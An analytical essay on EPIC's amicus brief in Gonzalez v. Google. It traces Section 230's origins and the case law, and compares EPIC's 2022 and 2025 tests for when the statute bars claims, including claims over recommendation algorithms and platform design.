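# EPIC's amicus brief in Gonzalez v. Google: Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

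## The lawsuit, Section 230 and EPIC's part in the case

*Gonzalez v. Google LLC* was a lawsuit over whether a video platform can be liable for recommending terrorist videos to its users. It reached the US Supreme Court in 2022 and gave the justices their first chance to interpret Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. EPIC proposed a test for distinguishing claims based on users' words from claims based on a platform's own conduct. Recommendation algorithms, which choose and order what each user sees, were hard to classify, and the Court disposed of the case in May 2023 without deciding which category they belong in.

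### The family's claims

Nohemi Gonzalez was a 23-year-old American student spending the fall of 2015 in Paris. On November 13, she was at a café with friends when three gunmen from the terrorist group ISIS fired into the crowd and killed her. ISIS carried out several other shootings and bombings in the city that day, and claimed responsibility the next day in a written statement and a YouTube video. The fullest account of these facts and her family's allegations is in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

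Her father, Reynaldo Gonzalez, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. Later versions of the complaint added other relatives and kept only Google, which owns YouTube, as a defendant. The family relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets Americans injured by an act of international terrorism recover three times their damages. Congress extended the act in 2016 to cover people who aid and abet such an attack. The family's lead claim, made under that extension, was that Google had helped ISIS by letting it use YouTube to recruit and spread its message. They also claimed that Google had conspired with ISIS and had itself given the group material support.

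That claim covered several things Google did or failed to do. Google had left ISIS accounts up after complaints, or had removed them and let them come back. It had placed ads on ISIS videos and shared the revenue with whoever posted them. Its algorithms had also recommended ISIS videos to viewers based on their viewing history and whatever else Google knew about them.

The plaintiffs alleged less about the Paris attacks themselves. They said that two of the twelve attackers had used social media to post links to ISIS recruitment videos and other jihadi videos on YouTube, and that one of the café gunmen had appeared in an ISIS recruiting video in March 2014. Neither allegation involves a recommendation. Google moved to dismiss the case at the outset, when a court takes the complaint as true, so no one ever tested any of the allegations with evidence.

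### The text of Section 230

The operative sentence of Section 230, which Congress titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is subsection (c)(1). Under it, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information ..." Courts divide the sentence into three requirements, and a defendant must meet all of them.

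To claim immunity under Section 230, a defendant must first be a platform or a user of one, which is rarely in dispute. Congress defined an interactive computer service as, roughly, anything that lets multiple users reach a computer server, and both sides agreed that Google qualifies. The definition also covers providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or that organize it, which fairly describes much of what a recommendation algorithm does.

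The shield applies only if the lawsuit also treats the platform as a publisher or speaker. Congress did not define "publisher," and most of the litigation is about this word. Courts have generally given it its everyday meaning, someone who makes material public, and have applied the shield beyond defamation to claims such as negligence, housing discrimination and securities fraud. They usually ask whether the legal duty the platform is accused of breaking comes from its role as a publisher. If it does, the shield applies.

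Finally, the information must come from somebody else. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Ordinarily that is the person who wrote the comment or uploaded the video. But because of the words "in part", a platform that helps to develop a post also becomes one of its providers and loses protection for it. Several appeals courts have asked whether the platform contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The standard example is the roommate-matching site Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their roommate preferences from prepared answers. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that the site was partly responsible for the discriminatory content that resulted. The site kept its protection for an open-ended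 "Additional Comments" box, where users wrote what they liked.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and the two kinds of liability

EPIC's argument depends on the history of the phrase "publisher or speaker" in defamation law. Under publisher liability, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter, for example, is liable for it just as the letter's writer is. Bookstores, libraries and newsstands are subject to distributor liability, which means they are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that what they carried was defamatory. In the early 1990s, it was unclear which rule applied to online services.

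The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York took up the question in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe, Inc.* (1991). CompuServe gave paying subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter of gossip about broadcast journalism. The developers of a rival, Skuttlebut, sued over items in Rumorville, one of which called their product a "new start-up scam." CompuServe had hired an outside company to run the forum that carried Rumorville, and that company had contracted with the newsletter's publisher. CompuServe had no opportunity to read an issue before it went up. The judge compared the service to an electronic library with no more editorial control than a newsstand, and applied the distributor's standard. CompuServe won because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known of the statements.

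Prodigy lost four years later because it moderated its bulletin boards, which most people would think was to its credit. Anonymous posts on its "Money Talk" board had called a stock offering a "major criminal fraud" and the Long Island brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired." Prodigy had advertised itself as a family-oriented service that controlled what appeared on its boards, and had likened itself to a newspaper. It used software to screen posts for offensive language and gave its "Board Leaders" a tool for deleting messages. Prodigy argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day, but the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court, held it to be a publisher in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Justice Stuart Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but found that Prodigy's policies, technology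 and staffing made it an exception.

Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit that October, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then, the two cases together meant that a service that ignored its users' posts had a better legal position than one that tried to clean them up. Ain argued that customers who wanted a moderated service would pay enough to cover the added risk, but Congress was not persuaded. Representative Christopher Cox told the House that the legal system had created "a massive disincentive" for the companies best placed to help, and he and Representative Ron Wyden wrote the amendment that became Section 230. Alongside (c)(1), a separate clause, (c)(2), protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith.

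So Congress plainly meant to undo the Prodigy ruling, but the statute's text is much less clear about whether it also meant to abolish the distributor's lesser liability. In *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 decision that set the pattern for later courts, the federal appeals court in Virginia held that distributors are a kind of publisher and that Section 230 covers them too. After that, a platform that knew about a defamatory post and left it up had the same protection as one that had never seen it.

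### Two appeals courts on recommendations

The Second Circuit had already ruled on nearly the same theory in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019) when the *Gonzalez* appeal was decided. The plaintiffs in *Force* were victims of Hamas attacks on five Americans in Israel, or the victims' families and estates. They argued that Facebook did more than publish Hamas's posts. They said it acted as a matchmaker, because its newsfeed picked out content likely to engage each user and its software suggested new friends.

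Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the majority, answered that publishers have always matched content with readers. He reasoned that placing an item on a homepage recommends it to readers, and that sites have long chosen what to show based on a visitor's language or location. Facebook's algorithms might make more and better matches, but Droney thought that withdrawing protection from publishers for becoming good at publishing would turn the statute "upside down". He also concluded that Facebook had not helped to develop the posts, because sending a post to an interested reader adds nothing to what makes it unlawful.

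Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this part of the case. He described an acquaintance who telephones an author, says he has read everything the author ever wrote, and passes on the contact details and works of another writer with similar interests. The acquaintance then calls three more times that week with more names. Katzmann wrote that one might call this person a matchmaker, but hardly the publisher of the other writers' work. He also relied on the word "the" in Section 230, which forbids treating a platform as *the* publisher of particular information that someone else provided, but doesn't generally protect everything publishing companies do. Katzmann considered a claim about the connections Facebook made between people to be a claim about Facebook's own acts.

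The majority replied that a man with a telephone is not an interactive computer service. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether introducing two people is the same act as publishing what one of them wrote. Katzmann conceded that the statute reaches far beyond the problem that prompted it, writing that Congress "grabbed a bazooka to swat the Stratton-Oakmont fly." The plaintiffs appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* in 2020.

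The Ninth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority on June 22, 2021. The Gonzalez family had argued that they were enforcing a simple duty not to support terrorists, the same duty that would stop Wal-Mart from selling ISIS fertilizer or knives. Judge Morgan Christen answered that the support Google had allegedly provided was publication itself, so the claim treated Google as a publisher. The family also argued that Google helped create the content by combining ISIS videos with selected advertisements and other videos in a "mosaic." Christen rejected this too, because Google's algorithms treated ISIS videos the same as anyone else's and chose what to show based on each user's own behavior, much as a search engine responds to a query. She limited her conclusion to content-neutral algorithms, writing that a platform does not lose its protection by using one "without more." The family had not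 alleged that Google designed its system to favor ISIS, and a complaint that could allege this might fare better.

Section 230 did not bar the claim that Google shared advertising revenue with ISIS, because Google could stop such payments without changing any videos on the site. The family still lost on this point because the court found that they had not made out the elements of a terrorism claim. In the same opinion, the court revived *Taamneh*, a related suit over a nightclub massacre in Istanbul. The trial judge in that case had not ruled on Section 230, and the court held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged aiding and abetting by Twitter, Google and Facebook.

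Judge Christen wrote that the majority shared the concerns about Section 230's breadth. Judge Marsha Berzon joined Christen's opinion in full but wrote separately that only precedent compelled the result, and she urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 covers machine-learning recommendations. Judge Ronald Gould dissented on that question and adopted Katzmann's view. The Ninth Circuit (2022) then refused to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Gould dissented again.

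On October 3, 2022, the Supreme Court agreed to hear both *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh*. The two appeals courts had agreed about recommendations, so there was no conflict to settle, but doubts had grown among individual judges, including Justice Clarence Thomas. EPIC (2022) described the question in *Gonzalez* as whether Section 230 shields Google from a suit alleging that it helps ISIS recruit members by recommending ISIS videos on YouTube. *Taamneh* concerned whether such help would amount to aiding and abetting.

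### EPIC and its brief

EPIC, founded in 1994, works on privacy and civil liberties. It filed its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) on December 7. The brief lists five EPIC lawyers: Alan Butler (counsel of record), John Davisson, Megan Iorio, Thomas McBrien and Grant Fergusson. In the opening statement of interest, EPIC says it regularly files in cases about privacy and harmful data practices and campaigns for government oversight of "abusive, exploitative, invasive, and discriminatory data collection systems and algorithms." EPIC had earlier filed an amicus brief in *Herrick v. Grindr*, a suit by a man whose former boyfriend had used fake dating profiles to harass him. The appeals court that decided *Force* had thrown out that suit under Section 230.

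EPIC sided with the family on how to read the statute, although the cover of its brief is marked "in support of neither party." EPIC agreed with the family that "treated as the publisher or speaker" takes its meaning from defamation and similar torts, so that a court treats a platform as a publisher when it makes the platform as liable as the original poster for the poster's words. EPIC closed the brief by asking the Court to reverse the judgment, which was in Google's favor.

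Still, the label has some basis. EPIC never argued that Google had aided ISIS, and its 31-page brief did not work through the family's aiding-and-abetting claim. It gave far more space to dating apps, credit reports and old yearbook photographs. EPIC wanted a rule under which courts would first ask whether the plaintiff could bring the same claim against the original poster, and it wanted that rule for a wide range of privacy and product-design suits unrelated to terrorism.

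Certpool's copy of the docket, *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*, lists 31 amicus briefs filed before Google's own brief, 11 of them marked as supporting neither side, and 48 filed after it. NetChoice, a technology trade association that had joined one of the briefs supporting Google, counted 47 on that side in *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in Support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google*. Meta, Microsoft, Twitter, Reddit, Craigslist, the Wikimedia Foundation and the US Chamber of Commerce all filed after Google did. Senator Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the two men who had written Section 230, also filed then, and they disagreed with EPIC about what the law meant.

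## EPIC's test for when Section 230 bars a claim

EPIC proposed that courts take each claim in a lawsuit separately and check it against three conditions. Section 230 would bar the claim only if all of them hold:

1. The plaintiff could bring the same claim against the original poster.
2. To win, the plaintiff must prove that the platform published or spoke harmful information.
3. The plaintiff does not allege that the platform provided, created or developed any of that information.

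If any condition fails, Section 230 does not bar the claim, and the platform must rely on other defenses. EPIC expected the question about the original poster to be enough to decide many cases. The rest of the test applies when the plaintiff could sue both the poster and the platform for the same thing.

### The derivation from defamation law

EPIC started from the rule that when Congress borrows a term from another body of law, the term keeps the meaning it had there. "Publisher" was a defamation term in the Prodigy ruling that led Congress to pass Section 230. In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to anyone other than the person it defames, so whoever first makes the statement is both its speaker and its original publisher. A newspaper that prints it is a re-publisher and has the same liability.

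The condition about the original poster follows from this. If treating a platform as a publisher means treating it as if it were the poster, any claim that does so must also work against the poster. A claim that nobody could bring against the poster must therefore be about something else, which EPIC thought would usually be the platform's own conduct.

EPIC's test might also amount to distributor liability. EPIC acknowledged that some claims would hold a platform liable "to a lesser degree" than the poster, which suggests a platform could be sued over a defamatory post it knew about and left up. But EPIC also wrote that platforms would be immune to defamation claims, and made no exception for platforms that had notice. It left the point unresolved in 2022 and later mostly sided with the platforms.

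### Four examples

If a user posts that a neighbor is a thief and the neighbor sues the platform for defamation, Section 230 bars her claim under EPIC's test. She could bring the same claim against the user, she has to prove publication, and the platform wrote none of the post. EPIC would give the same answer for related torts such as false light, which covers publicity that gives a misleading picture of someone.

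EPIC's own example is harder. Someone posts a woman's intimate images on an online forum without her consent, which violates a state law. She asks the forum to delete them under a state privacy law, and the forum refuses. Under EPIC's test, Section 230 bars her from suing the forum for the post itself, because she could bring the same claim against the poster. But she can't sue the poster for refusing her deletion request, because that duty belongs to the forum. EPIC would therefore let the deletion claim proceed, although both claims concern the same images. EPIC considered this ability to separate claims an advantage over the prevailing interpretations, which have difficulty with cases where the poster and the platform have both done something harmful. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on which statute the plaintiff invokes.

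In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon*, an insurer sued over a headlamp that ignited and set fire to a house. A third-party seller had listed the lamp on Amazon's site, and Amazon had fulfilled and shipped the order. Products liability often lets a plaintiff sue anyone in the chain of distribution, so a plaintiff could bring the same claim against the seller who posted the listing. EPIC would still deny Amazon immunity, because a plaintiff can prove that a lamp was defective without proving that anyone published anything. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, reached the same result in 2019, holding that the claim treated Amazon as a seller, not a publisher.

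Roommates.com, by contrast, loses its protection because its required questionnaire made the site a co-developer of the content, as EPIC agreed with the Ninth Circuit. The other two conditions are met, since a housing-discrimination claim over a stated preference could be brought against the user who stated it and depends on publication. The open-ended comments box meets all three conditions, so a claim over what users wrote there would fail, as it did in the actual case.

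### Credit reports, yearbooks and privacy laws

EPIC devoted much of its brief to companies that sell information about people who never signed up. MyLife and Public Data compile background reports on millions of people, and MyLife adds a "Reputation Score" meant to show how trustworthy each person is. Plaintiffs sued both companies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile consumer reports to maintain reasonable procedures for accuracy. The companies replied that the data came from others, and in 2021 two federal trial courts gave them immunity. The judge in the MyLife case extended immunity even to the reputation scores, because they appeared to derive entirely from third-party information.

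EPIC argued that these claims fail the test at the outset. The plaintiffs could not have sued the suppliers of the raw records for the same thing, because those suppliers have no duty to run an accurate reporting agency. EPIC wrongly asserted that only reporting agencies have responsibilities under the act. The act also imposes some on businesses that furnish information to those agencies, but this doesn't affect a claim about an agency's own procedures.

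The Fourth Circuit reversed the Public Data ruling in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022). It found that the company had materially contributed to the inaccuracies by omitting and summarizing information. EPIC welcomed the result but disagreed with the reasoning. If immunity depends on whether a company altered the data, an agency that copies an erroneous record word for word, with no procedure for catching errors, stays immune. Yet it harms the person in the report just as much as an agency that garbles a correct record.

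EPIC saw the same problem in *Callahan v. Ancestry.com* (2021). Ancestry had used people's old yearbook photos without their consent to attract subscribers. The judge dismissed all the claims, reasoning that Ancestry had not created the yearbooks and that adding an interactive button to a photo only added functionality. EPIC answered that the plaintiffs were complaining about an advertisement that Ancestry had made. Another California judge had ruled against Facebook in 2011 for turning users' "likes" into endorsements, but the *Callahan* judge thought Ancestry had changed its material too little for that ruling to apply.

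I find no reason in privacy law why using a stranger's face in an advertisement should be less objectionable when the image hasn't been retouched, and EPIC is persuasive on this point.

This kind of harm also doesn't depend on how cleverly the company repackaged its material. The amount of alteration still matters in some cases under EPIC's test, though. Courts would have to ask how much the platform contributed less often, but they would still have to ask when a plaintiff could also sue the supplier of the information and has to prove publication.

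EPIC also objected to asking whether publication was a but-for cause of the harm. The *Henderson* judges had accepted that the accuracy-procedures rule does not, on its face, require a report to reach anyone. But they suggested that the claim might still "functionally depend" on publication, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, which here would mean showing that the company had sent the inaccurate report to somebody. EPIC replied that the injury requirement determines only whether a federal court may hear the case, not what the defendant is liable for. A but-for rule would also defeat nearly every claim against an online publishing business, because nearly everything such a business does involves publishing.

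By the end of 2022, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia had passed comprehensive privacy laws requiring companies to let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. EPIC argued that Section 230 bars none of these duties, because they concern how a company keeps and processes data. This is convincing for records the public never sees, such as a profile of someone's browsing habits. EPIC did not distinguish these records from public posts, for which the argument is less convincing because courts ordinarily treat removing content as a publisher's decision.

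### Meritless suits and over-removal

Narrower immunity means more lawsuits, including bad ones, but EPIC replied that courts can dismiss bad suits early without Section 230. Plaintiffs must plead plausible facts, show a concrete injury and state a valid legal claim. In the headlamp case, the Fourth Circuit denied Amazon immunity, but Amazon still won because the court found that it had not sold the lamp. EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed in a suit against the dating app Grindr, also cited *Quinteros v. Innogames*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not justify dismissal but upheld the dismissal because the plaintiff had not stated a valid claim.

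That answer works when a claim fails as a matter of law, but less well when the outcome depends on facts a judge usually can't determine from the complaint, such as whether a safer design was available. The operator of a small forum may value Section 230 mainly because it ends a case before the expensive exchange of evidence, and EPIC did not address that cost.

Critics also fear that platforms facing more liability would delete lawful posts to be safe. EPIC pointed out that its test preserves immunity for most claims over users' speech. If platforms still removed too much, EPIC thought the laws imposing liability would be at fault. It gave the example of state laws against sharing information about abortion, which it expected courts to strike down under the First Amendment.

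This is the weakest argument in the brief, because a constitutional law can also lead to over-removal. A platform gains little from any single post and can lose a lot by defending one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the CompuServe ruling in effect created a notice-and-takedown system, in which a service risked liability if it didn't act on a complaint. The deletion claim that EPIC would allow has a similar effect, because once a request arrives, deleting the post is easier than finding out whether the law requires it.

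In later briefs, EPIC cites the aftermath of *HomeAway v. Santa Monica*, a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not excuse home-rental sites from a city ban on booking unregistered properties. EPIC observed that the sites did not go out of business. Their survival does not show that they avoided removing too much, and EPIC offered no figures on how many listings or posts came down. HomeAway had argued that removing listings nobody could book was its best business option. The court answered that the ordinance did not *require* removal. That may be a sensible legal distinction, but the worry is that platforms will have an incentive to remove too much even when the law does not require removal. EFF, a digital-rights group, raised this worry again in litigation over casino-style games, warning that liability for processing payments would push app stores and other platforms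 to censor users.

### The 2025 test

EPIC has since adopted a different test, which it explains most fully in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Common Sense Media* (2025). EPIC filed the brief in the Ninth Circuit with three other organizations and eleven legal scholars, in support of states suing Meta over features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by teenagers.

The new test is built around the moderator's dilemma, the choice that the Prodigy ruling forced on platforms: police all user content, moderate none of it, or stop hosting it. EPIC argued that Congress passed Section 230 to spare platforms that choice, and that courts should apply it only to claims that would bring the choice back. To identify those claims, a court would ask two questions about the legal duty behind each one:

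- Would the duty necessarily require the platform to monitor, edit or remove user content?
- Does the duty arise solely because the platform hosts or moderates user content?

Section 230 applies only if both answers are yes. Otherwise, the platform can avoid liability without removing or changing its users' speech. HomeAway, for example, could refuse a booking and leave the listing up. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that a website's owner knew sexual predators were using the site to find victims and failed to warn her. The owner could have posted a warning without changing anything its users wrote.

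The second question comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and Yahoo promised to remove them but didn't. Both of her claims would have required Yahoo to take the profiles down. The Ninth Circuit barred the claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had undertaken, because the service was removing content, which any platform that moderates does. It allowed the claim based on the promise. EPIC explained that Yahoo could have avoided that duty by not making the promise, without changing how it moderated.

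### Where the two tests diverge

The tests give the same result for ordinary defamation claims, which Section 230 still bars, and for the headlamp claim, which it allows because Amazon's alleged duty came from selling goods. A platform that helps create unlawful content also still loses protection, under a separate requirement of the statute.

The outcome is less certain for the woman's claim over the deletion request. Under the 2022 test, Section 230 does not bar the claim because she could not bring it against the poster. Under the 2025 test, the answer to the first question depends on which of EPIC's wordings a court uses. EPIC's summary describes a duty to monitor *all* user content and remove whatever is unlawful, but a forum can honor one deletion request without monitoring anything. The body of the brief describes a duty to "monitor, edit, or remove" content, which plainly covers deleting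 the images. *Barnes* supports the broader wording because Yahoo already knew which profiles were at issue.

The outcome would then depend on where the duty comes from. The woman would argue that it comes from a privacy law covering every business that holds personal data, whether or not it hosts posts. The forum would answer that it holds her images only because it hosts what users upload, and that it could escape the duty only by no longer hosting uploads. She has the better argument if the law is that general, but the forum probably wins if lawmakers wrote it specifically for sites that host user posts.

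EPIC's later position on notice makes the forum's argument stronger. Its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in the litigation over casino-style games, discusses *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), a case about child sexual abuse material that users had reported. EPIC accepted that Section 230 barred claims that would have required Twitter to remove whatever users reported. It reasoned that this duty arose from offering a reporting tool, so platforms might respond by withdrawing the tool. A platform can't avoid a statutory deletion right that way, but a court could still see both as requirements to remove content on notice.

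The difference is clearer in *Barnes*. Barnes could not have sued her former boyfriend for Yahoo's carelessness in removing his profiles, so the 2022 test would have allowed the claim that the Ninth Circuit barred. The 2022 test also has a loophole. If a state made platforms alone liable for every defamatory post they host, nobody could bring that claim against a poster, so the 2022 test would allow it even though the law would recreate the Prodigy rule. The 2025 test would bar the claim.

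### EPIC's explanation for the change

EPIC has presented the new test as a description of Ninth Circuit law, not as a correction of its earlier proposal. The two questions were already in EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay as Amici Curiae* (2023), filed that August with a children's advocacy group, which said the court's decisions had "converged on an important limiting principle." EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2023), filed that November, reinterpreted the headlamp case to fit the test. It argued that Amazon's duty came from selling, so it didn't matter whether Amazon would have to monitor listings. Neither brief explains what happened to the question about the original poster.

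The most likely reason is the change of court. The Supreme Court was free to adopt a new rule in *Gonzalez*, but a Ninth Circuit panel has to follow *Barnes*, and the 2022 test can't produce the result in *Barnes*.

Meta disputes EPIC's description of Ninth Circuit law. At a Massachusetts hearing in December 2025, Meta's lawyer said that the Ninth Circuit does not base its test on the moderator's dilemma. McBrien and Iorio (2025), in *Meta's Attorney Said We Were Wrong About Section 230*, replied for EPIC that the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly said the statute's purpose is to avoid that dilemma. They cited *Calise v. Meta* (2024) as the clearest statement of the two-part test.

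*Doe v. Twitter* poses a more serious problem for EPIC's test. The judges wrote that immunity applies if either the duty comes from the defendant's status as a publisher or avoiding liability requires the defendant to act as one. EPIC dismissed the sentence as "inelegantly phrased dicta," a remark not necessary to the decision. *Barnes* supports EPIC's reading, since Yahoo could keep its promise only by removing content and the claim survived anyway. But the *Twitter* judges barred three claims without expressly analyzing where the duties came from, and EPIC had to supply that analysis itself.

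## Applying the test to recommendation algorithms and platform design

EPIC's brief treats recommendation algorithms as one kind of platform design. It bases its argument on two lawsuits over phone apps, neither of which depended on a recommendation.

### Herrick v. Grindr and Lemmon v. Snap

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend made fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and used them to send men to his home and workplace, an average of 16 a day over six months. Many came expecting sex and drugs that Herrick had never offered. According to his complaint, Grindr ignored more than 100 requests to remove the profiles, as well as a court order, and claimed it didn't have the technology. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it lacked safety features that similar apps had, and that Grindr had failed to warn users of the danger. He did not sue over the words in the profiles, but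 the Second Circuit held in 2019 that Section 230 barred the suit.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of car-crash victims sued Snapchat's maker over a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. They said the filter encouraged dangerous driving, and some users did try to reach 100 miles per hour while using it. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed.

EPIC would let both claims proceed. Herrick could not have sued his former boyfriend for designing a defective app, and a design claim does not require proof that anyone published anything. The two courts differed over causation. As EPIC reads *Herrick*, the Second Circuit barred the claim because Herrick would have had no reason to sue if his former boyfriend had never posted. The Ninth Circuit accepted that publication could be a but-for cause of the crash, but it focused on the duty Snap had allegedly breached, to design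 a reasonably safe product. Snap would owe that duty even if users posted nothing.

The cases differ because a driver could crash while using the speed filter without ever sharing the picture, whereas Herrick's injuries all came through profiles and messages that another user wrote. One fix he wanted was for Grindr to block the IP addresses of people it knew were abusing others, which would have kept their posts off the app. This makes no difference under the 2022 test. Under the 2025 test, a court could call that a duty to remove user content, and Herrick would then have to rely on the argument that the duty comes from product design.

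### LinkedIn, housing advertisements and YouTube's controls

EPIC was more cautious about algorithms than about platform design. In its headings, it wrote that claims about platform design "do not" treat a company as a publisher, but that claims about algorithmic design "need not." It also listed what YouTube does with a new video: put it on the uploader's profile, screen it for rule violations, recommend it to viewers based on their behavior, and analyze its performance for the uploader. EPIC classified putting the video on the profile as publishing and analyzing its performance as not publishing, but it did not classify the recommendations. It instead gave three examples in which, it argued, the harm doesn't depend on any particular post.

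In 2018, LinkedIn revealed that it would redesign an algorithm that matched applicants with jobs, after discovering that it favored men. The software did not use gender, but it picked up differences in behavior, such as men applying for more jobs they weren't qualified for, and so showed men more senior openings. EPIC compared this to Snap's speed filter and suggested a products liability claim. The bias did not come from any job posting or user profile, and it would have persisted if employers had posted different jobs. The case is easy under the 2022 test, since nobody could sue an employer over how LinkedIn ranked its vacancy. But products liability mostly compensates people for physical injury and property damage. A woman who missed out on a senior job would probably do better under employment-discrimination law, which the brief doesn't discuss.

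The housing example relies on the Fair Housing Act. Platforms sort their users into segments by demographics, interests and location, then sell advertisers access to those segments. EPIC argued that if some segments reflect race and the platform asks advertisers which ones they want, the platform helps to develop the discrimination, as Roommates.com did with its questionnaire. An apartment advertisement with innocuous text can still reach only white users, and removing it would leave in place the targeting service that caused the harm.

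Here, though, the question about the original poster doesn't help the plaintiff, because an advertiser who chose to exclude Black renters could also face a Fair Housing Act claim. EPIC has to rely on the platform's own contribution. That argument is weaker if the platform offers no racial segments and its software learns by itself to show a neutral advertisement mostly to white users. A plaintiff would then do better to argue, as with LinkedIn, that the advertiser didn't choose to exclude Black renters and that the platform alone determined the ranking.

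The YouTube example concerns "dark patterns," the Federal Trade Commission's term for designs that trick or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. EPIC said that some of YouTube's settings for controlling recommendations were false or missing, while others were hard to find and let viewers object only after watching a video. The relevant laws are Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and its state equivalents. This example is the most convincing because YouTube created the misleading controls and could fix the problem by making them work or describing them accurately.

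EPIC also cited the legal scholar Pauline Trouillard's point that companies write their algorithms before users create the posts. This timing doesn't prove much, because a platform's rule against nudity also exists before anyone posts a nude picture, and a lawsuit over how the platform enforces that rule would still be about publishing.

EPIC's evidence on YouTube came from *YouTube Regrets* (2021), a Mozilla study by Jesse McCrosky and Brandi Geurkink, and from a review of the settings by the design group Simply Secure. Mozilla had volunteers install a browser extension and report videos they wished they hadn't watched. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 volunteers in 91 countries sent in 3,362 reports, 71% of them about videos that YouTube had recommended. These figures don't show whether the controls worked. They also don't show how often YouTube recommends bad videos, because the volunteers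 decided what to report.

Mozilla tested the controls in a later study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and McCrosky, with data from 22,722 volunteers. Clicking "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and clicking "Not interested" prevented 11%. EPIC didn't cite this study, although it came out before the brief and supports the argument better.

When EPIC filed, no court had decided whether Section 230 bars products liability claims over recommendation algorithms. EPIC noted that at least 28 plaintiffs had brought such claims over allegedly addictive designs. Legal scholars disagreed about how far products liability should apply to algorithms.

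### The Gonzalez claim under the 2022 test

EPIC wrote that its question about the original poster "can resolve the dispute in this case," but did not show how. The analysis of the test below is not EPIC's own.

Under EPIC's first condition, Google is immune only if the family could bring the same claim against someone who uploaded ISIS videos. The Anti-Terrorism Act applies to any person who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. An uploader who knew what the recruitment videos were for could in principle be such a person, though the family would still have to connect the videos to the Paris attacks. If "the same claim" means the same cause of action, the condition holds and Google may still be immune. If it means a claim over the same conduct, the condition fails because the uploader didn't recommend anything, and Section 230 would not bar the claim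 over recommendations.

EPIC presumably meant the same conduct, since its first question can settle a case by itself only when the answer is no. But its headlamp example suggests otherwise, because EPIC treated products liability as a claim that a plaintiff could bring against both the seller and Amazon, even though they had done different things.

A court following the headlamp example would next ask whether the family must prove that Google published harmful information. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur*, filed in *Gonzalez*, observes that communicating content is not an essential element of an Anti-Terrorism Act violation. People can also help terrorists by providing money or explosives. A court that looked only at the elements of the statute would therefore let the claim proceed. But it would also have to allow a claim that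 Google merely left ISIS videos up, and even the family accepted that Section 230 covers hosting.

A court could avoid this by asking what the family had to prove about Google. The family argued that Google helped ISIS by showing people the group's videos. In the defamation sense that EPIC relied on, publishing only means communicating something to another person, and a video that plays automatically for a viewer seems to qualify.

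The remaining condition is that the family does not allege Google helped create the harmful information. The family says ISIS and its supporters filmed, edited and posted the videos. The Department of Justice agreed that recommending a finished video does not make YouTube a developer of that video. The condition is met unless the recommendation itself is the harmful information.

The 2022 test could allow only the recommendation claim, allow the hosting claim as well, or bar both, depending on how a court reads it. To reach the result EPIC seems to have wanted, a court would have to decide that recommending a video is a different act from publishing it, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

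### A feed built to maximize usage

The 2025 test depends on what the duty would require Google to do and where the duty comes from. Google could stop recommending ISIS videos by monitoring everything users upload to find them, or by not recommending videos at all. EPIC could therefore argue that the duty does not *necessarily* require monitoring, but doing so would be uncomfortably close to telling a platform that it can avoid liability by hosting less.

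The source of the duty is also debatable. Everyone has a duty not to aid terrorists, which favors the family. But the duty of care in *Barnes v. Yahoo* was also general, and the Ninth Circuit still barred that claim because the careless act was failing to remove content. In its 2025 brief, EPIC accepted that Section 230 might bar a claim that a company acts unfairly by providing a service that contains harmful content. The 2025 test probably bars the family's claim too, because it resembles that one: the same algorithm would have harmed nobody by recommending cooking videos.

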